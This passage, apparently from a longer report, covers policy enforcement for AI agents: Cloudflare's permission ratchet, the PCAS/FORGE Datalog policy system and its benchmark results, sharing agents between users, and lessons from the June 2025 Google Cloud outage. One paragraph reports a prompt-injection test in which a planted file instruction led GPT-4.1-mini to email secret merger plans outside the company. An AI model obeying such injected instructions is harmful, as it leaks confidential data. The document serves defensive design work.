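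The agent waits for the slowest component, so if the harness is ready in 5 milliseconds and the network controls take 300, the wait is 300 milliseconds. A run with one such change has this wait only once, however many calls it makes. The wait can be longer when the system has to examine a whole response before classifying it, because the harness then can't stream any of it to the model.

Each extra component also adds a way for the change to fail. If five components each confirm on time in 99.9% of cases, and their failures are independent, all five confirm on time in about 99.5% of cases, so about one protected read in 200 fails. These numbers are illustrative, since Silverlock reports no measurements. The enforcement points also share a store of permissions that must fail closed, so if it failed, every agent that relies on it would lose access to protected data.

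Silverlock expects a broad ratchet policy to refuse harmless work along with attacks. He suggests collecting refusals and unused permissions as evidence, and letting a policy owner decide whether to change the template for later runs. The evidence can mislead, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden call until it looks routine, and a permission unused for months may be there for emergencies.

The ratchet is less suited to limiting small payments that add up. A company could set it to remove the refund permission once refunds reach a certain total, but the ratchet keeps state only within one task. If the support agent handles each ticket as a separate task, the ratchet never adds together fifty refunds on fifty tickets.

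### A record of what depended on what

*Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes PCAS, a similar academic system that does have measurements. PCAS takes an existing agent and a set of formal rules and adds a check before every action.

PCAS records each message, tool call and result as a point in a graph, with an arrow from each event to the later events that depended on it. It can't trace a call to particular sentences in the model's input, so in practice it treats the call as depending on the whole conversation up to that point. When the agent proposes an action, the PDP can follow the arrows back to everything that might have influenced the action.

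The graph is most useful when several agents work together. Suppose one agent reads the confidential file and sends a summary to a second agent, which emails it to a customer. The graph contains a path from the file to the email, even though the second agent's log has no record of a confidential read.

Rule authors write policies in a language based on Datalog, in which each rule derives new facts from existing ones. Here is a simplified policy for the confidential file, where `:-` means "if":

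```
// A later event depends on an earlier one if an arrow joins them,
Depends(later, earlier) :- Edge(earlier, later).

// or if a chain of arrows does.
Depends(later, earlier) :- Depends(later, middle), Edge(earlier, middle).

// Refuse outside email that depends on a confidential read.
Denied(email) :- OutsideEmail(email), ConfidentialRead(file),
                 Depends(email, file).
```

The second rule refers to itself, so it covers a chain of any length. Palumbo and colleagues point out that Cedar, the language behind Amazon's AgentCore Policy, can't follow such a chain. Datalog can follow it and is still guaranteed to finish evaluating the rules.

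An agent that can run its own code may be able to pass data along without the graph recording it. For example, it could save the file's contents to disk for another program to read, and the graph would contain no arrow between the two. PCAS also handles small payments awkwardly. Its rules can add up amounts, but a limit such as three refunds per customer per day needs manual bookkeeping, which Palumbo and colleagues call error-prone.

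In a test of the confidential-file problem, a user asked an assistant to summarise a file about a company, and the file contained an instruction to email secret merger plans to an outside address. With only a written policy in its prompt, GPT-4.1-mini sent the plans in all five runs. When PCAS enforced a rule that blocked outside email when both untrusted and sensitive material were involved, the plans were not sent in any of five runs, and the assistant could still email a quarterly report to a colleague every time. The rule worked as intended, but five runs of one attack on a small model are little evidence of how it would perform in an office.

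### From 48% to 93%

The larger test used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated customers under a company's written policy. Palumbo and colleagues picked three airline tasks and three retail tasks, each meant to provoke a particular violation. In one, a customer wants to cancel a flight they booked by accident, which isn't a covered reason, and then says their plans changed.

Three models attempted each task five times with the policy in the prompt, and five times with PCAS enforcing the rules and no written policy in the prompt. That made 90 runs each way. The table shows how many passed:

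| Model | Policy in the prompt | PCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Total | 43 of 90 (48%) | 84 of 90 (93%) |

This rise from 48% to 93% is better read as a rise in task success, though Palumbo and colleagues describe it as a rise in compliance. A run passes only if the agent also completes the task correctly, and none of the six failures under PCAS involved a violation.

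Enforcement improved task success because each refusal came with an explanation. With the policy in its prompt, Claude added unrequested baggage to a booking in four of five runs. PCAS refused such bookings, and Claude corrected them. GPT-5.2 did worse with PCAS on the same task, passing twice instead of four times. It chose the wrong payment method or left out a passenger. Palumbo and colleagues call these reasoning errors, but the lack of a written policy in the prompt may have contributed, and five runs are too few to tell.

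PCAS made runs about 20% longer on average, mostly because agents had to try again after a refusal. Claude's airline runs rose from 43.7 to 63.5 seconds. The average cost fell by about 3% because the prompt no longer contained a 2,000-word policy.

The jump to 93% is a poor guide to ordinary work, because Palumbo and colleagues chose tasks that provoke violations. For a later, expanded version of the paper, which calls the system FORGE, they ran all 164 airline and retail tasks four times per model and kept the written policy in the prompt throughout. Across their combined published results, the success rate was about 83% without enforcement and 86% with it. For 387 of the 492 pairings of task and model, FORGE never refused anything and success hardly changed. For the other 105, success rose from 39% to 70% on airline tasks and from 74% to 82% on retail tasks.

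The gain is smaller partly because the benchmark mainly checks the final state of the database, so an agent can break a rule on the way and still pass. In 17 of the retail runs without enforcement, the agent looked up product information before verifying the customer's identity, and 13 of those runs received full marks.

The expanded version also relaxes the February version's rule against cancelling accidental bookings, which was too strict because the airline allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. The original test recorded no wrongful refusals, presumably because none of its customers qualified for cancellation.

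### What a broad restriction can cost

The expanded version also uses the AgentDojo benchmark to test how much useful work a history-dependent policy prevents. Palumbo and colleagues compared two policies. The broader one, from an earlier system called FIDES, blocks consequential actions once the agent has read untrusted material, and also restricts where confidential material can go. The narrower one checks where each argument came from, so an agent that has read a suspicious email can still pay someone the user named.

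| Policy | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Broad (FIDES) | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| Checks each argument | 62.5% | 0.9% |

In all three cases, the system also reminded the model of the user's request after each batch of tool results. Both policies stopped nearly all the attacks, but the broad one prevented more than half of the ordinary work the agent would otherwise have finished.

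Cloudflare's ratchet is also broad, because one protected read changes the permissions of the whole run. It could still block much less useful work, since each template suits one task and can keep allowing the outputs that task needs. The nightly reconciliation agent, for example, would still be able to post its summary. But a company that lets agents do varied, open-ended work would find it harder to predict which permissions to keep.

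### Which decisions people should make

A company that asks a person to approve every action a rule might wrongly refuse could send that person too many requests. Silverlock, like Fisher and Galluzzo at NIST, expects people in that position to approve requests without reading them. He cites the precedent of User Account Control, a Windows feature that asked users to confirm so many changes that they learned to ignore the prompts.

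The workload alone makes careful approval unrealistic. If the shop's agents handle 1,000 tickets a day and each ticket takes 40 tool calls, a supervisor who spends five seconds on each call would need more than 55 hours to approve one day's calls. Almost all the calls would be harmless, so the supervisor would have little reason to expect the next one to be harmful.

Silverlock reserves two kinds of decision for people: creating or changing task templates, and releasing high-risk actions that the current permissions already include. Each release covers a fixed resource and scope for a limited time. The supervisor's decision on the $500 refund would be of the second kind. All other actions go ahead or fail according to the policy.

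Nobody can restore a permission that the ratchet has removed from a running task, so a compromised agent can't get it back by sending a plausible request to a busy manager. The manager would have to authorise a new task.

This arrangement makes template reviews very important, because a policy owner who approves an overly broad template gives the extra permission to every later run, whereas a supervisor who wrongly approves one refund costs the shop at most $1,000. If the system proposes dozens of template changes a week, policy owners could start approving them without reading them too. Silverlock offers no data on how carefully people would review the changes.

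### One agent, several people

The Agent Access Model assumes that the system can determine whose authority a task uses before the task starts. Silverlock says he isn't comfortable claiming that anyone can build end-to-end access control for shared agents today.

Suppose Alice and Bob share an agent in a team channel. Alice is allowed to see revenue figures, but Bob isn't. The agent summarises a discussion using a source that only Alice can read, and then Bob asks it a question. If the answer draws on Alice's source, it leaks the figures. The agent could use only material that both are allowed to see, but then it is less useful to Alice. Reusing a stored answer is also risky, because the system may have prepared it with Alice's permissions.

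The model can't be left to decide what Bob may know. Silverlock cites CI-Work, a benchmark of simulated office work in which privacy violations occurred in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases. He suggests labelling every document, tool result and stored answer with the permissions behind it. The system would compare those labels with Bob's permissions before material reaches the model and again before an answer reaches Bob.

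Labelling what the model writes is the hard part, because one sentence can combine several sources. The system could follow PCAS and treat each answer as depending on everything in the conversation. That would protect the revenue figures, but Bob might get no answer when he asks for the date of the next meeting.

Cloudflare already has to deal with this among its own staff. In May 2026, it gave all its employees an agent workspace called Cloudflare OS, which thousands of them use every day. Under Cloudflare's rules, when someone shares an agent, the access other people get through it should reflect their own permissions, not the owner's.

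*Data Read by Agents* (2026), an outside developer's reading of the Cloudflare OS source code, describes how the software applies such a rule to shared workspaces. In its example, Alice runs human resources and uses payroll data to make a chart of average salaries. She then shares the workspace with Bob, a manager who isn't allowed to see payroll data. Checking Alice's original call wouldn't keep payroll information from Bob, because she was allowed to make that call.

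Cloudflare OS therefore keeps a list of every controlled source that the workspace has read. When Bob tries to open the workspace, the software checks his permissions for each source on the list and keeps him out if any are missing. If Bob is already a member, it blocks Alice's agent from reading payroll data there. Some sources are so sensitive that only the owner may read them. Once the agent reads one, nobody new can join the workspace and the agent can no longer fetch pages from the public web.

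The list is complete only if the connector for each outside service reports everything it reads. Web requests and calls to models also go through separate controls, so no single check covers everything that leaves a workspace.

The software also doesn't examine what the agent made from the data. Alice might be free to tell Bob the average salary, but he still can't open the workspace that contains it. Members can share only what all of them may read, which is the restrictive option that Silverlock describes. For anything else, Alice has to work in a separate workspace without Bob.

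## The Google Cloud outage of June 2025: when the central check fails

On 12 June 2025, one faulty policy entry crashed the service that checks requests to Google Cloud, and dozens of Google products began returning errors worldwide. Every design described so far has some version of this risk, because each one checks the agent's actions before they happen.

The service is called Service Control. Before a Google Cloud product carries out an API request, Service Control checks that the caller is authorised, the request complies with policy, and the customer is within its quota (the limit on how much it may use). In effect, it is a policy decision point (PDP) that most of Google's cloud products share.

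### A policy entry with blank fields

Google's own incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), is the fullest account. On 29 May, Google added extra quota checks to Service Control. It installed the new code one region at a time so that a fault would show up before it could spread. But the faulty part ran only in response to a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout.

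The new code couldn't handle missing values. It also lacked a feature flag, a switch that would have let Google turn the feature on gradually, starting with its own internal projects. Google thinks a flag would have exposed the fault before it reached customers.

Two weeks later, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, an automated update wrote a policy entry with blank fields to Service Control's database. The failure then unfolded as follows:

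1. The database copied the entry to every region within seconds, because Google manages quotas globally.
2. Service Control in each region read the entry and ran the faulty code for the first time.
3. The code tried to use a value that wasn't there, and the program crashed.
4. The program restarted, read the same entry and crashed again.

Service Control already ran separately in each region, with a regional database. This is close to the arrangement of central rules with local evaluators, which lets each region keep checking requests if it loses its link to the centre. On 12 June the links were working, so the same bad entry reached every evaluator.

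### Forty minutes to fix, three hours to recover

Google's engineers found the cause quickly, but recovery took much longer:

| Time since the start | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Engineers are investigating |
| 10 minutes | They know the cause and are preparing to switch off the faulty check |
| 25 minutes | The off switch is ready to roll out |
| 40 minutes | The rollout is complete, and smaller regions begin to recover |
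| 1 hour | Google posts its first public notice |
| 2 hours | Every region except us-central1, in Iowa, has recovered |
| 2 hours 40 minutes | Service Control has recovered in us-central1 |
| 3 hours | Google's official end of the incident |
| 7½ hours | The last product recovers |

The two-hour and three-hour marks come from Google's preliminary report (2025), and the last from the updates collected in Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025). Google had built the off switch along with the new feature, but still needed half an hour to prepare it and roll it out. The trade publication BTW Media criticises Google for not having the switch ready to use.

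Recovery took longer in us-central1 because the copies of Service Control there all tried to read the same database table as they restarted, and overloaded it. Service Control did not use randomised exponential backoff, the usual way to prevent this, in which each program waits a random time before trying again and waits longer after each failure. Engineers had to limit how many copies could restart at a time and send some of the traffic to other databases.

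The first public notice was late because Google's status page depended on the systems that had failed. Kyrala (2025), in *Incident Review*, describes the same difficulty at GitLab, which hosts software projects on Google Cloud. Its engineers received more than 17 alerts within minutes, but they couldn't open a support case because Google's console was down. They also couldn't open their own handbook, which contained the escalation procedure.

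### What kept running

Existing streams and rented infrastructure, such as virtual machines that were already running, kept working. Requests to Google's APIs often failed, including requests to read stored files, start new machines or call a Gemini model. GitLab could not avoid the outage by moving its traffic, because the outage affected all three of its zones equally.

An agent that needs a decision for every tool call would be in the same position as those API callers. Its program would keep running and the model could keep proposing actions, but a gateway that fails closed would block all of them. If the online shop's 1,000 daily tickets are spread evenly over the day, about 125 would arrive during a three-hour outage.

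### How far the comparison goes

The crash did not depend on which software was calling or what it requested, so a PDP for agents could crash in the same way on a malformed refund rule. The six cyber agencies warn about this sort of single point of failure. The outage provides no evidence about how well a PDP judges an agent's actions, because the faulty check concerned quotas and the callers were software of every kind.

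A smaller incident on 27 February 2026 did affect AI agents. A configuration change disrupted a safety filter that all Gemini models share, and Google (2026) reported nearly two hours of errors for customers calling those models. Google's *Service Health* (2026) lists the company's own customer support agent among the affected products. Although the filter checks for safety rather than permission, one change to a shared check again stopped many services that depended on it.

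A damaged PDP might give wrong answers as well as fail to answer. In *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025), ThousandEyes, which monitors internet services, reports timeouts and server errors during the June outage, but also responses that meant the caller lacked permission. It infers that some copies of Service Control read the blank fields as a refusal. Google describes only crashes, so the refusals may instead have come from applications that could not complete their own checks.

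Either way, a gateway should distinguish a refused request from one that never received a decision. If it reports an outage as a refusal, the support agent may tell an honest customer that the shop has rejected the refund.

### Failing open and failing closed

After the outage, Google promised to split Service Control into separate modules that fail open. Open Agent Passport and Cloudflare's Agent Access Model fail closed. Both choices make sense because the checks prevent different kinds of harm.

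If Google skips quota checks for three hours, some customers may use more than their share. Google's *Rate Limiting* advises developers to accept all requests when the rate limiter is unavailable, because most customers don't reach their limits in normal use. Google also deliberately returns occasional errors from the quota service, so that developers can't build a product that stops working without it.

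If a shop skips authorisation for three hours, an attacker can empty its refund budget, and the shop may never recover the money. An agent could also permanently delete records.

A third option is to reuse the last decision. Google's *Method* page for `services.check`, the call used to check with Service Control whether an operation may proceed, recommends keeping each result for 60 seconds, and for much longer if the service returns errors. This lets work continue without allowing every request, but it relies on permissions that may be out of date, a problem that Zanzibar's consistency tokens limit.

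Whether a check can safely fail open depends on what it prevents, not on its form. The shop's limit of $2,000 in refunds a day is a running total, like a quota, but failing open would allow refunds beyond that limit. Even an ordinary rate limit can matter more for agents than for Google's typical customers, because an agent stuck in a loop could reach it in minutes.

Cloudflare had to use both approaches on the same day. Its storage service, Workers KV, relied partly on an outside cloud provider that failed (Hartman and Desai, 2025, *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025*). ThousandEyes lists Cloudflare among the companies that Google's outage affected.

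Cloudflare Access, which controls logins to companies' internal applications, failed closed, refusing every login that depended on a person's identity. For Turnstile, which distinguishes people from bots, engineers switched off the failing calls so that visitors could get through. As a result, someone could reuse a valid token, which normally works only once.

Access still accepted programs that logged in with service tokens or mutual TLS, because those logins didn't need the missing identity data. If a company used Access for both its agents and its employees, the agents could therefore have kept working while the employees who supervise them were locked out.

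### A rule for each type of action

The shop could decide in advance what its gateway does with each kind of tool call when the PDP is unreachable:

| Action | Without a decision from the PDP | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a delivery date | Use cached permission for up to an hour | A stale permission does little harm |
| Read one customer's address | Use cached permission for up to five minutes | Nobody can undo a disclosure, but it is a small one |
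| Export many customers' records | Refuse | Nobody can undo a large disclosure |
| Draft an email | Allow, but don't send it | Staff can delete a bad draft |
| Pay a refund | Refuse, or pass it to a person | The money may be gone for good |
| Delete records or change permissions | Refuse | The damage may be permanent |
| Count calls against a rate limit | Continue, up to a fixed local cap | The shop can correct the count later |

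The time limits are examples. BTW Media suggests choosing the behaviour by similar criteria, including whether the action is reversible, how fresh the stored policy is, and the potential for fraud.

The gateway has to store this table itself, since it can't fetch the table from the PDP during an outage. Whoever takes over refunds also needs a way to issue them that doesn't go through the broken PDP.

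Cached permissions are of limited use if the gateway stores only individual answers. Suppose the PDP allowed a lookup of order 8841 at 10:00 and went down at 10:05. If the agent requests order 8902 at 10:10, the gateway has no cached answer for it. The gateway would need a copy of the rule (for example, that the agent may look up any order belonging to the customer on its current ticket) and a local evaluator to apply it.

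An attacker who can take the PDP offline can also exploit these exceptions, which is a good reason to keep cached permissions short-lived and exclude exports from them.

### How much downtime to expect

A PDP that is available 99.9% of the time sounds reliable. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so agents that fail closed would be stopped for

0.001 × 43,200 ≈ 43 minutes a month.

A tool call often needs several services to work at once, such as an identity service, a gateway and a PDP. If each is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all three are available for

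0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 99.7% of the time.

The agents would then be stopped for more than two hours a month. A second PDP that can take over from the first appears to help enormously, but only if the two don't fail together:

| Arrangement | Availability | Stopped per 30-day month |
|---|---|---|
| One service | 99.9% | 43 minutes |
| Three services, all needed | 99.7% | 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Two PDPs, either sufficient, with independent failures | 99.9999% | 3 seconds |
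| Two PDPs, with a tenth of each one's downtime shared | 99.99% | 4 minutes |

A bad policy entry that reaches both PDPs makes them fail together. In June 2025 such an entry reached all of Google's regions, so having many copies of Service Control made little difference. Google's three hours of downtime would use up more than four months of the downtime that a 99.9% availability target allows.

Redundancy also takes ongoing work. Cloudflare had previously kept Workers KV's data with more than one outside provider. Its *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance* (2025) explains that the company moved to a single provider earlier in 2025, partly because the copies became inconsistent and partly because of the extra work. Cloudflare knew this was riskier and meant it to be temporary, but the remaining provider failed before its replacement was ready.

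Checks can also fail at random, outside a long outage. If one check in a thousand fails this way, a task with 200 tool calls has an 18% chance of at least one failed check. Retrying each failed check once cuts that chance to about 0.02%, provided the two attempts fail independently. During an outage like Google's, the retry fails too.

### Safer policy changes and their costs

The most direct remedy is to release policy changes in stages, as companies already do with code. The shop might send a new policy to 1% of its gateways, wait ten minutes, send it to 10%, wait again, then send it to the rest. If Google had started with one small region, the crashes would probably have stopped there. Google has promised to send out such data gradually in future, leaving time to detect problems.

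Cloudflare reached the same conclusion after two more outages, on 18 November and 5 December 2025. Cloudflare (2026) attributes both to configuration changes that reached its whole network within seconds, although the company already released software in stages. By May 2026, it was rolling out most internal configuration changes gradually and reversing them automatically if something went wrong.

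A gradual rollout delays changes, which matters most in an emergency. Cloudflare's December change was part of an urgent effort to protect customers from a newly found software vulnerability. At the shop, a 20-minute rollout would let a hijacked agent keep acting through some gateways for up to 20 more minutes. The shop could keep a fast route only for suspending one named agent, and send every other change through the slow one. The fast route would still need testing, because a request with a blank name might suspend every agent.

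Staging also fails to catch a fault if nothing triggers it in the early stages, which is how Google's faulty code passed its staged rollout. Validation can catch some of these faults before the rollout begins. A validator could reject entries with blank fields, or load each new entry into an isolated copy of the PDP and run typical requests against it. Somebody has to keep the validator consistent with the real PDP. A validator also can't detect a well-formed mistake, such as a refund limit of $2,000 where the shop meant $200.

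If a PDP receives a policy it can't read, it can keep using the previous one. Cloudflare calls this "fail stale" and now prefers it, choosing between failing open and failing closed only when no good earlier version is available. The old policy may still grant a permission that the new one was meant to remove, so the PDP should also raise an alarm.

Regional isolation limits how far a failure can spread. On 20 August 2026, cable maintenance in Oregon congested Google's network and disrupted its identity and access service there, but Google's *Service Health* (2026) reports that other regions were unaffected. Customers who had prepared for a regional failure could move their work to another region, which wasn't possible in June 2025.

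Isolating regions makes shared limits harder to enforce. If the shop divides its $2,000 daily refund limit equally among four regions, one region may refuse a refund after paying out $500 while the others have money left. The other regions also need spare capacity to take over when one fails. When one of Google's London data centres lost power in October 2026, the redirected work overloaded neighbouring zones, and Google reported that some customers' attempts to switch to those zones failed.

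Local evaluators with signed copies of the policy can keep working when the central service is down. The shop's policy server would give each version a number and an expiry time, and sign it. Before using a copy, the evaluator would verify the signature to detect tampering, and refuse any version older than the one it already had, so that an attacker couldn't restore a more generous limit. It should also save the copy to disk so that the copy survives a restart. PingAuthorize, a commercial decision service from Ping Identity, loses its cached responses from other services in a restart or outage unless the customer has set up separate storage for them.

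A longer expiry time improves availability but weakens control. With a one-hour expiry, the shop's agents would have stopped partway through a three-hour outage, but an evaluator cut off from the centre could honour a revoked permission for most of a day if the expiry were 24 hours. The shop could reasonably use the longer period for lookups and the shorter one for refunds. A signature wouldn't have helped with Google's blank fields, because the policy server would have signed them too.

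Spreading out retries prevents the overload that delayed us-central1. Suppose 6,000 evaluators restart together and the policy database can serve 100 a second. Even if they take turns perfectly, the last one waits a minute. If they all send requests at once and retry every second, the database may spend much of its time on requests that have already timed out. Random waits that lengthen with each retry reduce the load to what the database can handle, but they keep some evaluators offline longer than necessary. Gateways that fail closed will block their agents' calls while the evaluators are offline.

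None of this works if the people repairing the broken service need that service to give them access. During its 2025 outages, Cloudflare's own security systems kept staff from the tools they needed. The company has since built backup authorisation routes for 18 important services, and more than 200 people practised using them in April 2026. The shop would need a similar route for its policy editor, so that a bad policy can't block its own correction. Such a route is also attractive to attackers because it bypasses the normal check.
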